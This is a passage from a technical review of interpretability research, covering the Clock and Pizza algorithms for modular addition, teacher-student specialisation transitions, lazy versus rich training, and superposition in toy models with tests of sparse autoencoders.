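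*Distance irrelevance* uses only the score of the correct answer. It is the standard deviation of this score among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. In a network that uses only the Pizza algorithm, the correct score depends only on a − b, so the measure is 0. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

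Neither measure is a perfect classifier. Constant attention passes on little besides the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients are nearly symmetric whatever the neurons compute from that sum. Zhong and colleagues therefore use gradient symmetry to rule out a Clock and distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza. But distance irrelevance is undefined for a pure Clock, which gives every correct answer the same score and makes the ratio zero divided by zero, so the value for a real Clock reflects its imperfections.

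### Varying attention and width

To move between the two versions, Zhong and colleagues replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones and α is the *attention rate*. Setting α = 0 gives constant attention, and α = 1 gives standard attention. They drew α at random between 0 and 1, first for one-layer networks of width 128, then for one-layer networks with widths from 32 to 512, and finally for networks with two to four layers.

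In the one-layer networks, the Pizza dominates at low attention rates and the Clock at high ones. The attention rate at which the Clock becomes dominant rises almost linearly with network width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number. Extrapolating this trend, they trained networks of width 1,024 with full attention and, after several tries, got one that fits their definition of a Pizza.

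Zhong and colleagues don't give the total number of networks, but the two-algorithm map covers a minority of them. It includes only networks with perfect validation accuracy and embeddings that form circles. Of the trained one-layer networks, 34 per cent had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The others arranged their numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the algorithms those networks use for future study.

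The paper is inconsistent about how sharp the boundary is. Zhong and colleagues describe "sharp" phase transitions in the introduction, but when discussing the results they call the change continuous and suggest that some networks are hybrids, with a Clock on some circles and a Pizza on others. They drew the line on the map by first sorting the networks with fixed cutoffs (gradient symmetry above 0.98, distance irrelevance below 0.6) and then fitting a logistic regression, which would produce a line even if the change were gradual. The sweep shows that the typical solution depends on attention rate and width, but not that it changes abruptly.

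### Mistaking a Pizza for a Clock

Suppose an analyst who knows the Clock from Nanda and colleagues receives a constant-attention network. The network has perfect accuracy and its embeddings lie on circles, as the analyst expects. Deleting the main frequencies from the network's outputs should also ruin its accuracy, because both algorithms build their scores from the same sines and cosines of c.

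The next check is to fit the Clock's formula to the output scores. In Nanda and colleagues' network, it explained 95 per cent of the variance. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tried the same fit on a constant-attention network, which should be a Pizza. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance, more than in Nanda and colleagues' network, while the Pizza formula explained only 86 per cent, so this check favours the Clock.

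Yip and colleagues traced the misleading result to a weak second signal. Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency but also slightly to twice that frequency, and this adds a term proportional to

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The term favours the correct answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the Pizza is weak. If its strength were 0.42 times that of the main term, for example, the factor in front of cos(w(a + b − c)) would vary between 0.42 and 0.72, whereas a pure Pizza's factor varies between 0 and 1. The sum would then look much more like a Clock, whose factor is constant. When Yip and colleagues kept only the part of the output that comes from absolute values, the ranking reversed, with the Pizza formula at 99 per cent and the Clock at 85 per cent.

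Zhong and colleagues had seen the same correction and called it an "accompanying pizza". Their test avoids the problem by keeping only one circle of the embeddings and refitting the outputs. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent and fell to zero at certain values of a − b. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the standard network.

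| Check | What a Clock should give | Constant-attention network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | Passes |
| Embeddings | Circles | Circles | Passes |
| Clock formula fitted to all outputs | Close to 100% | 98% (Yip and colleagues) | Passes |
| Clock formula fitted to one circle | Close to 100% | About 75% | Fails |
| Accuracy with one circle | Unrelated to a − b | Zero at some values of a − b | Fails |
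| Gradient symmetry | Low | 0.99 | Fails |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0.17 | Fails |

An analyst would naturally run the passing checks first, because they test for features a Clock must have. The others look for properties that the Clock's formula rules out, such as symmetric gradients. An analyst could derive these checks from the formula without knowing about the Pizza, and Zhong and colleagues found their first discrepancies this way.

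The fit to all outputs also illustrates how a tool's reading can become wrong while its score stays high. The fit is high on both sides of the boundary, which indicates a Clock on both. If the Clock and the Pizza really are different algorithms, that reading is wrong on the Pizza side.

### Are they one algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a more general procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number modulo 12 from its remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4. For example, 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 or by 4, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does so. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so each frequency instead narrows the answer down to a set of numbers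 that lie close together on its dial, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate. The number of frequencies the networks need grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

The evidence covers networks with one to four layers, many hyperparameter settings, and both versions of attention. In nearly all of them, the input to a first-layer neuron is close to the sum of a cosine of a and a cosine of b, both with the same frequency. But McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template and accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can carry it out, so their account is compatible with a boundary between two implementations.

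Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the implementations match too. They analyse all the neurons of one frequency together. Before the ReLU, each neuron has the value cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where the phases φ and φ′ vary from neuron to neuron. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, these values are combinations of two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Those are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and they fill a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the values are combinations of four quantities and the shape is a torus, the surface of a ring. Neither case gives the circle that Zhong and colleagues' Clock should produce after attention.

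They then examined two networks published by Zhong and colleagues, labelled Pizza and Clock. Both showed the disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99 per cent of the variance in the plotted frequency. They also trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, the distributions for the two attention versions were 0.02 to 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from the distribution for networks that receive the two embeddings side by side and form a torus.

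This is strong evidence against the Clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, in which attention finishes the multiplication before the neurons begin computing. It is weaker evidence against Nanda and colleagues' account, which divides the multiplication between attention and the neurons and relies heavily on the neurons' outputs.

It does not show that the two kinds of network are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed the older measures and found that their values overlap between architectures, so neither measure always identifies the architecture. But the two attention versions were still 0.77 apart on gradient symmetry, where the largest distance between any two architectures was about 1.4. The paper describes this gap as small in the text but labels it very strong in the accompanying table. The networks with standard attention also contain some neurons with a term in a +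 b, which comes from multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that attention acts as a weak non-linearity, so the multiplication that distinguishes the Clock is weak but still present.

The comparison also covers only the two ends of the range, α = 0 and α = 1, so it can't show whether networks change abruptly, gradually or not at all in between. The two versions differed in learning rate and weight decay as well as attention.

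The boundary therefore remains, but it now separates networks that share a first step and differ in how much multiplication attention adds. Because this is a difference of degree, a gradual change is more plausible than a jump between unrelated algorithms. Papers from 2026 still use different terms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that one task has several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the work that unifies them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses neither name and describes two-layer networks as a majority vote among frequencies.

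Whether the analyst with the constant-attention network made a mistake depends on what the interpretation was for. Both kinds of network add by combining a few frequencies, so that part of the interpretation is correct. But the Pizza's scores depend on the distance between the inputs, and someone who assumed they didn't would not expect a damaged network to fail on nearly opposite numbers.

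## When a network's neurons come to match the true features

Before researchers could check a tool on the modular addition networks, they had to reverse-engineer each one, and they still disagree about what some of them compute. The *teacher-student* setting avoids this difficulty. A researcher gives one network, the teacher, random weights and uses it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, learns from the labelled examples. Because the researcher knows the teacher's weights, they can compare the two networks to see whether the student has found the features that produced the labels.

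In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) worked out how the result depends on the amount of data. With few examples, the student can predict fairly well although none of its neurons resembles a teacher neuron. Above a threshold number of examples, its neurons line up one to one with the teacher's, a change called the *specialisation transition*.

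### The setting

The teacher has d inputs, k hidden neurons and one output,

y = (1/√k) Σ vᵢ σ(Wᵢ·x/√d) + noise,

where Wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i and σ is a fixed function such as ReLU. The readout weight vᵢ sets how strongly the neuron affects the output. The true features are the k directions Wᵢ. The student has the same architecture and must find these directions from n examples.

Barbier and colleagues let all three sizes grow together, with k/d fixed at γ and n/d² fixed at α. The number of inner weights, kd, then grows at the same rate as the number of examples. In many of their simulations d is 150 and k is 75, which gives 11,250 inner weights. At α = 1 the student trains on 22,500 examples, or two per inner weight.

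The theory describes an ideal student, which is given every detail of how the teacher was made except its weights. The student uses Bayes' rule to compute the *posterior*, the probability of each possible set of weights given the data. A typical student is a random draw from the posterior, and averaging the predictions of many draws gives the lowest expected error any method can achieve. The theory therefore describes what is possible with the data, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary training achieves this.

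### Learning combinations of neurons

The function σ has a linear part, a quadratic part and higher-order parts. The teacher's linear part depends on only d numbers, so the student learns it perfectly. The quadratic part depends on a d × d matrix that mixes the weights of all the neurons, and the student learns this matrix gradually as α rises. The cubic part has about d³/6 coefficients, more than half a million when d is 150. The student has too few examples to learn them separately, so it can get them right only by finding the teacher's neurons, which determine all the coefficients. Until then, the higher-order parts act like extra noise in the labels.

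A small example shows why the quadratic part does not determine the neurons' directions. Suppose a teacher network computes x₁² + x₂² with two neurons, one squaring x₁ and the other squaring x₂. A student whose neurons square (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 has the same output for every input, yet its neurons point 45° away from the teacher's. If the neurons cube their inputs instead, the two networks differ. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the teacher's output is 1 and the student's is about 0.71.

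Two order parameters track what the student has learned. One measures how well the student's quadratic matrix agrees with the teacher's. The other is the *neuron overlap* q, the average of Wᵢ(student)·Wᵢ(teacher)/d after pairing up the neurons. It is 1 if the paired neurons are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the first phase, q is zero in the limit of large networks. Each student neuron has a small overlap, of order 1/√k, with every teacher neuron and doesn't match any particular one.

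For ReLU neurons with equal readout weights, Barbier and colleagues' formula for the error beyond the unavoidable noise comes to

error = 0.080 m + 0.011 − g(q),

where m is the unlearned share of the quadratic matrix, and g(q) rises from 0 at q = 0 to 0.011 at q = 1. Learning the matrix can therefore reduce the error from 0.091 to 0.011, a factor of eight, without a single neuron matching. Only a positive neuron overlap can remove the rest.

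When σ has no quadratic part, as with tanh, test error instead stays flat throughout the first phase and drops suddenly at the threshold.

### Comparing two free entropies

To locate the threshold, Barbier and colleagues compare specialised students, whose neurons match the teacher's, with unspecialised students, whose neurons do not. The posterior probability of each group depends on how well its members explain the data and how many members it has. Unspecialised students are far more numerous, but specialised ones fit the data better, and this advantage counts for more as examples accumulate.

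The *free entropy* combines the two considerations. It is the logarithm of a group's total weight in the posterior before normalisation, divided by the number of examples. The threshold is the smallest α at which the specialised group's free entropy is at least as high as the other group's. A small difference in free entropy can mean a large difference in probability, because it is multiplied by the number of examples and then exponentiated. With 22,500 examples, a difference of 0.001 makes one group about six billion times as probable as the other.

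The jump has the same origin as the one in the three-layer chain at the start of this report, where two minima of the loss became equal. When the two free entropies become equal, the specialised solution already has a sizeable neuron overlap, so the typical student's overlap jumps from zero to that value. On either side of the threshold, the less probable solution often persists as a *metastable* state, in which an algorithm can stay for a long time.

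The threshold depends heavily on label noise. For ReLU neurons, equal readouts and γ = 0.5, it falls from α ≈ 5.54 (about eleven examples per weight) at a noise variance of 0.1 to α ≈ 0.5 (about one example per weight) at a noise variance of 0.0001.

These results are not rigorously proven, because the calculation uses the replica method, a heuristic technique from the physics of disordered materials, and assumes that the outputs of typical students follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The predicted errors agree well with simulations, apart from small deviations near some transitions. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, later replaced the two formulas with one that covers both phases, but they do not expect it to be exact.

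### What a neuron-level tool could find

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) examines which of the teacher's features a deeper student network can learn from a given amount of data, and describes this as a question about interpretability. It measures the overlap directly from the weights and does not test any interpretability tool. Still, the theory implies that in the first phase, a tool that reads single neurons has no correct match to find between the student's neurons and the teacher's, even when test error is already falling. This is an inference, not an experimental result.

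For this kind of tool, the first two of the report's three claims are nearly the same. The neuron overlap is the order parameter of the transition. It is also the score someone would get on a recovery test by presenting the student's neurons as the true features, so the score jumps when the overlap does. This argument does not apply to tools that look for something other than neurons. For example, a method that extracted the quadratic matrix from the student's weights would find a partly correct answer in both phases.

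A causal test could fail to reveal that a student neuron doesn't match a true feature. In the two-neuron example, deleting the student neuron that responds to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 lowers the output by exactly the square of that quantity, as an interpretation of the neuron would predict. That interpretation describes the student correctly but not the teacher. It may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know how the student computes its answer, but an auditor who takes the neuron for a real factor behind the labels would be mistaken.

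Comparing two ideal students trained on the same data would show whether their neurons match the teacher's. The students are independent draws from the posterior, so on average they overlap with each other exactly as much as each overlaps with the teacher. If their neurons do not match each other, they do not match the teacher's either.

### Strong features first, and early layers first

The single threshold applies to teachers whose neurons all have equal readout weights. When the readouts differ, neurons with a larger effect on the output specialise at a lower α, because the data contain a stronger signal about them. Barbier and colleagues tested a teacher with tanh neurons and readouts of ±1.34 and ±0.45, in equal numbers. The neurons with strong readouts specialised first, and those with weak readouts needed more data. If the readouts follow a Gaussian distribution, the theory predicts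 an infinite sequence of small transitions, so the overall change looks smoother.

A network between two such transitions is in both phases at once, so a neuron-level tool would be right about the strong neurons and wrong about the weak ones. Researchers who validated the tool on the neurons with the largest effects would overestimate its accuracy on the rest.

Specialisation can also be uneven across layers. In networks with two hidden layers, tanh neurons and Gaussian readouts, Barbier and colleagues found that the first layer specialises before the second. Their equations require this order, because the second layer's overlap can be positive only if the first layer's is. The student can also learn the product of the two weight matrices partly independently of the matrices, much as a shallow student learns the quadratic matrix without learning the neurons. With equal readouts, the change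 is more abrupt, and the second layer and the product are learned together.

For three or more hidden layers, the theory covers only functions σ without constant, linear or quadratic parts. In these networks, all layers specialise at the same threshold, but just above it the overlap is highest in the first layer and decreases with depth. The student also needs more data per layer to specialise when the teacher is deeper.

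### Narrow networks that agree on the wrong features

In *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025) studied networks with far fewer hidden neurons than inputs (10 and 500 in their simulations). Their student minimises the training loss plus a weight decay penalty, which makes it closer to practice than the ideal student. They mapped its phases for different amounts of data and strengths of weight decay, using the error function (a smooth S-shaped curve like tanh) as the activation function σ.

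The student network has three phases. With little data and strong weight decay, its neurons match neither the teacher's neurons nor those of other students. With enough data, they specialise, meaning that they come to match the teacher's neurons. With weak weight decay and an intermediate amount of data, the student enters a *memorisation* phase, in which students trained from different starting points have neurons that match each other's but are unrelated to the teacher's.

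In the memorisation phase, agreement between training runs is not a reliable check on whether a feature is real, because the runs agree by fitting the same data in the same wrong way. The check works for the ideal student because student-student overlap equals student-teacher overlap. This equality holds only if the student's assumptions match the process that generated the data, and minimising a loss with an arbitrary weight decay breaks this condition. When data are scarce, students in the memorisation phase also generalise worse than those whose neurons match nothing, so the best strength of weight decay jumps as the amount of data grows.

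Whether specialisation is abrupt depends on the activation function σ and on the noise in training. With the error function, the overlap jumps at every noise level that Pérez Ortiz and colleagues examined. For the same ReLU architecture and teacher, it grows continuously at a moderate noise level but jumps when the noise approaches zero, which is the case closest to ordinary gradient descent.

### Enough data, but no fast way to use it

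Past the threshold, the data favour specialised students, but training may not find them. A *statistical-to-computational gap* exists when the data contain enough information to solve a problem but no known algorithm can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

Barbier and colleagues tested for such a gap with Adam, a standard training algorithm, on ReLU networks with α = 5, ten times the threshold for that level of noise. At this α, an unspecialised solution has an error of about 0.012 and a specialised one about 0.00001. They counted the updates Adam needed to bring its error below that of the unspecialised solution, and repeated the test for increasing d.

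When the readout weights were all equal, or randomly +1 and −1, exponential growth fitted the times better than a power law at each of three error levels. With Gaussian readouts, the comparison was inconclusive. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to explore the weights and eventually samples from the posterior, gave the same pattern. For teachers with inner weights of ±1 and discrete readouts, a simpler Monte Carlo method found the specialised solution only when it started near the teacher's weights, which no real learner could do.

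These tests show only that several popular methods struggle. Barbier and colleagues also adapted a fast algorithm that estimates the quadratic matrix directly. It reliably reaches the error of the unspecialised solution but, by design, cannot get below it. Whether any fast algorithm can do better for the hard teachers is an open question.

In narrow networks, gradient descent needs extra data to specialise. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that it specialised only at about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for the error function, well above the predicted thresholds. On the same noise-free task, the ideal learner makes no errors once it has at least one example per weight.

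Networks with two hidden layers can also get stuck before both layers specialise. In the tests by Barbier and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo settled in a state where only the first layer had specialised, whereas Adam stopped improving when its error matched that of a network in which neither layer had. The comparison is imperfect because the Adam runs used less label noise and also trained the readouts, but it suggests that the choice of training algorithm can determine which layers have readable neurons.

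Making the student wider can improve its predictions without making its neurons match the teacher's. For a ReLU teacher with 100 hidden neurons, an equally wide student trained with Adam levels off at twice the error of the ideal unspecialised prediction. A student with 500 neurons performs like an average of five separate students, which lowers the error by 40 per cent, to 1.2 times the ideal unspecialised error. Barbier and colleagues propose that the wide student in effect contains five unspecialised solutions. If so, its neurons are still as unrelated to the teacher's as those of the narrower student.

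The gap also lets researchers repeat the controlled experiment from the three-layer chain in a network with many features to find. Above the threshold, a student that starts near the teacher stays specialised, while one that starts from a random point can remain unspecialised for a very long time.

### Lazy and rich training

Researchers also commonly sort networks by how much their internal features change during training. In *lazy* training, the features barely move from their random starting values, while in *rich* training they adapt to the task. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019) that the scale of the network's output can determine which occurs. If the output is very sensitive to the weights, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data.

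The two-layer chain illustrates this. After its initial output is subtracted, a chain with both weights equal to u has slope u² − u₀², where u₀ is the starting weight. To reach a slope of 1 from u₀ = 10, the weight only has to grow to 10.05, an increase of 0.5%. From u₀ = 0.1, it has to grow to 1.005, ten times its initial value. Both chains then compute the same function, but only the second chain's internal activations have changed substantially.

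In a lazy network with many neurons, the hidden layer keeps its random directions, and the network in effect learns how to combine them. Barbier and colleagues compared an ideal student with 75 hidden neurons to a model with more than 33,000 fixed random ones. The random model had about three times as many adjustable numbers but made larger errors, because it could not align its neurons with the teacher's. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) interpret delayed generalisation as a late move from lazy to rich training.

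Rich training does not always produce readable neurons, and the teacher-student results of 2025 show that the two-way split is too coarse. In the first phase of Barbier and colleagues' theory, the student adapts its inner weights to the data because it has to match the teacher's quadratic part. They call this *weak* feature learning and reserve *strong* feature learning for recovery of the teacher's weights. In the memorisation phase in narrow networks, the neurons are adapted and reproducible but still wrong.

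| State of the network | Inner weights adapt to the data | Neurons match across students | Neurons match the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Barely | No | No |
| Unspecialised | Yes | No | No |
| Memorisation (narrow networks) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specialised | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Measuring how far the weights have moved since the start of training would separate the lazy state from the other three, but would not show whether the neurons match the true features. Not every network fits into a single row, because its strong neurons or its first layer can be specialised while the rest of the network is not.

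## How sparsity decides the way a network stores features

In most of the previous section's experiments, the student had as many neurons as there were features, so every feature could have its own. A language model probably has to handle far more features than it has dimensions. It can drop some of them, or it can store several along overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Researchers have studied both outcomes in a model small enough to solve almost completely, where the result depends largely on how rarely the features occur.

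### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a network to pass n numbers through a layer with only m dimensions and then recover them. Each number xᵢ is the value of one feature. It is zero with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network assigns each feature a vector Wᵢ and adds these vectors in proportion to the feature values. The output is

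x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where the vectors Wᵢ are the columns of W, and b contains one adjustable constant per feature. The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature and summed over the training inputs:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

The features are the inputs themselves, so the weights show directly how the network stores each one. Elhage and colleagues define the *dimensionality* of a feature, the fraction of a dimension it occupies, as

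Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. Suppose all vectors have length 1. If feature i is orthogonal to the others, the denominator is 1 and so is Dᵢ. If it forms an opposed pair with feature j, so that Wⱼ = −Wᵢ, the denominator is 1 + (−1)² = 2 and each feature has half a dimension. Three vectors at 120° in a plane give 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and a regular pentagon gives 2/5. A feature that the network has not learned has a dimensionality of 0.

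### Why rare features share

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a network must fit two features into one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, its expected squared error is p.

Alternatively, the network can store the two features as an opposed pair, h = x₁ − x₂, and output ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second. If only the first feature is active, h is 1, and the ReLU changes the second output from −1 to the correct value, 0. The network fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both outputs are 0. This happens with probability p² and the error is 2, so the expected error is 2p².

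Sharing therefore has the lower error when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 instead of 0.05. The comparison slightly favors sharing, because the first network could output the second feature's average value instead of 0. That would reduce its error to p(1 − p) and move the break-even point to p = 1/3. At the break-even point, the better arrangement changes abruptly, and the length of the second feature's vector jumps between 0 and 1.

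Elhage and colleagues mapped this choice for two features in one dimension, varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The network ignores the second feature, stores both features in opposite directions, or gives the second the whole dimension and drops the first. They calculated the loss of each arrangement and showed that the loss curves cross. The lowest attainable loss has a kink at the crossing, which makes the transition first-order, like the jump in the three-layer chain. Trained networks produced a similar map.

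Networks with more features can arrange them in more ways. In a model with five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the two most important features each get their own dimension when all features are always active. At 80 per cent sparsity the network stores four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it stores all five as a pentagon. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stays near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because opposed pairs, which fit two features into one dimension, are such an effective arrangement.

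### A replication and its artefacts

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) retrained the toy model with 20 dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. Bal tested seven levels of sparsity, with three random seeds for each combination, and counted a feature as having its own dimension if its score was above 0.9.

| Sparsity | 1 feature per dimension | 2 per dimension | 4 per dimension | 8 per dimension |
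|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The share falls to zero by 80 per cent sparsity whenever there are more features than dimensions. More crowded networks need more sparsity for this to happen, although Bal's caption says they need less. At 30 per cent sparsity, the networks with two features per dimension had mostly changed, while the more crowded ones had not changed at all.

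The entries of 1.00 in the last three columns can't be taken literally, since 160 features can't each have their own dimension when there are only 20. They come from Bal's version of the formula, which uses Wᵢ in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues use Ŵᵢ. If a network only projects its input onto 20 orthogonal directions, as the best linear network would, Bal's formula gives every feature a score of 1, while the original formula gives an average of 1/8. The fall in the scores therefore probably marks the point where the network stops compressing linearly and starts to rely on the ReLU. The sweep covers only seven levels of sparsity, which is too few to show whether that change is a jump.

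The column with one feature per dimension served as a control, because the network has room for every feature and features don't need to share dimensions. In the first sweep, however, about 8 per cent of its features appeared to be in superposition at 95 per cent sparsity, and 82 per cent at 99 per cent. When Bal increased the training from 1,500 steps to 8,000, the superposition disappeared. A feature that is active in one example out of a hundred rarely affects the gradient, so the network learns it slowly. Stopping training after a fixed number of steps had produced what looked like a separate phase, as it had in the maps of grokking.

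Bal also reports a third regime, *diffuse sharing*, in the most extreme setting, with 160 features and 99 per cent sparsity. The network had kept the features, since their vectors were long, with an average squared length of 1.40, and the loss was low. Yet every feature scored about 0.08, low enough to suggest that it was missing. Each feature overlapped slightly with many others instead of sharing a dimension with one partner. The original formula gives a score of about 0.11, which is close to an equal share of the 20 dimensions (0.125) and above Bal's cutoff for a missing feature. The arrangement is real, but it looks more like ordinary superposition without pairs than a new phase.

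### Partial and full representation

A theory in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, September 2026) makes such an arrangement less surprising. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in each input, and varied the width m. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with long vectors and a group with vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups. As the width grows, the first group expands until it includes every feature. Guo and colleagues call these phases *partial* and *full representation*.

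Their order parameter is r/n, the share of features that the network represents, where

r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴

and sᵢ is the length of feature i's vector. If k features have vectors of equal length and the rest have none, r equals k. The share reaches 1 without a jump, so the transition is continuous, and it becomes strictly sharp only in the limit of large networks. Each feature is still clearly in one group or the other, even though the share changes smoothly.

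The transition comes from a balance between the error from dropping a feature, which doesn't depend on the network's width, and the interference from keeping it, which decreases as the network gets wider. The two become comparable at a critical width of order E log(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number active at once. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this gives about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. Sparser inputs lower the critical width, and rarer features are the last to get a vector.

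In Bal's most extreme setting, about 1.6 features are active at a time, and the formula gives roughly 7 dimensions. The network has 20, so we would expect full representation under the theory, although the theory assumes many more active features.

Both phases contain superposition, since r is larger than m in each, but the network leaves some features out only in the partial phase. In that phase, a tool that finds no trace of a feature may be right, even though the feature is present in the data.

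*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much superposition can help in a network that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and omits the constants b. Let p be the probability that a feature is active and d the number of dimensions. Compared with a network that always outputs zero, a network with orthogonal features can reduce the loss by at most order pd. With a cube and more than d³ features, superposition can reduce it by order pd³, provided p is below about 1/d³. For ten dimensions, this reduction is up to a hundred times as large, ignoring constants, when each feature is active in fewer than one input in a thousand. When features are active more often, the upper and lower bounds diverge, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The proof confirms that extreme sparsity makes superposition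 worthwhile, but it doesn't locate the transition in a ReLU network.

### Weight decay as a second control

Unlike sparsity, which is a property of the data, weight decay is a setting that a developer chooses. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to set the strength of superposition in a version of the toy model where some features occur more often than others. They varied the weight decay from −1 to 1, where negative values make the weights grow instead of shrink.

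Strong weight decay leads to weak superposition, in which the network represents mainly the most frequent features, with barely any overlap. Low or negative weight decay leads to strong superposition, in which the network represents all the features and they interfere with each other. This is probably because weight decay penalizes vectors of the same length equally, while a rare feature reduces the error less often. Rare features then lose their vectors first, much as the weakest correlations disappear first in the linear networks at the start of this report.

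Liu, Liu and Gore also found evidence that openly available language models are in the strong superposition regime, where the toy model's loss falls in inverse proportion to width. They warn that more superposition may make a network harder to interpret. This is plausible, but they measured losses and overlaps, not the accuracy of interpretability tools. "Weak" and "strong" describe the two ends of a range and don't imply a sharp boundary.

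### Matching a feature without responding to it

Bal tested a tool, but only on one toy network and not across a phase boundary. The network had eight dimensions and 32 features of decreasing importance, with 95 per cent sparsity. It represented the 22 most important features and dropped the rest.

Bal then trained *TopK* SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on the network's activations. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. A feature counted as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and an entry's, ignoring the sign, was at least 0.90. With k = 4, the SAE recovered all 22 features for every seed. With k = 13, it recovered only 11 per cent on average, although its reconstruction error was lower. On average only about one of the 22 features is active at a time, so k = 13 lets the SAE spread a feature over many entries.

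For the causal tests, Bal matched each feature to its most similar entry and ran two interventions. In the *ablation* test, only the feature being tested was active, and Bal set its matched entry to zero. If the match is good, this reduces the network's output for that feature and leaves the other outputs almost unchanged. In the *steering* test, the feature was absent and Bal activated the matched entry, which should raise the feature's output. Bal defined *specificity* as the change in the intended output divided by the average change in the others.

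The median ablation specificity was 169 for the well-trained SAE (k = 4) and zero for the degraded one (k = 13). The degraded SAE's median was zero because 17 of its 22 matched entries never became active in 500 inputs that contained their feature. Bal calls such matches *causally inert*. The well-trained SAE had two such matches, both with a cosine similarity above 0.9999. A second run, which Bal designed to be exactly repeatable, gave different numbers for the degraded SAE.

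| SAE | Run | Features recovered | Inert matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-trained (k = 4) | First | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Well-trained (k = 4) | Repeat | 22 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Degraded (k = 13) | First | 11% on average over three seeds | 17 of 22 matches, good or poor |
| Degraded (k = 13) | Repeat | 18 of 22 | 3 of 18 recovered features |

According to the abstract, up to 77 per cent of features that passed the recovery test were inert. That figure is 17 out of 22, but Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed, with a similarity of 0.92. Most of the others were probably poor matches that the ordinary test would have rejected. The two failures in the well-trained SAE are more worrying because their directions matched almost perfectly.

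Both cases come from pairs of features that point in opposite directions. In the toy network, features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998, and the same dictionary entry is the best match for both. The entry points along feature 1 and activates whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 8 is present, the network's activation points the other way, so the entry's raw value is negative. The SAE's encoder passes only positive values, so the entry stays at zero. The recovery test still counts feature 8 as found because it ignores the sign.

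Steering still works, because the researcher can set the entry to a negative value that the encoder would never produce. Doing so raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310. In the repeat run, Bal found five such cases across the two SAEs, with steering specificities from 143 to 310 and ablation effects of exactly zero. An auditor could therefore use the entry to switch the feature on but not to monitor it, because the entry would never respond.

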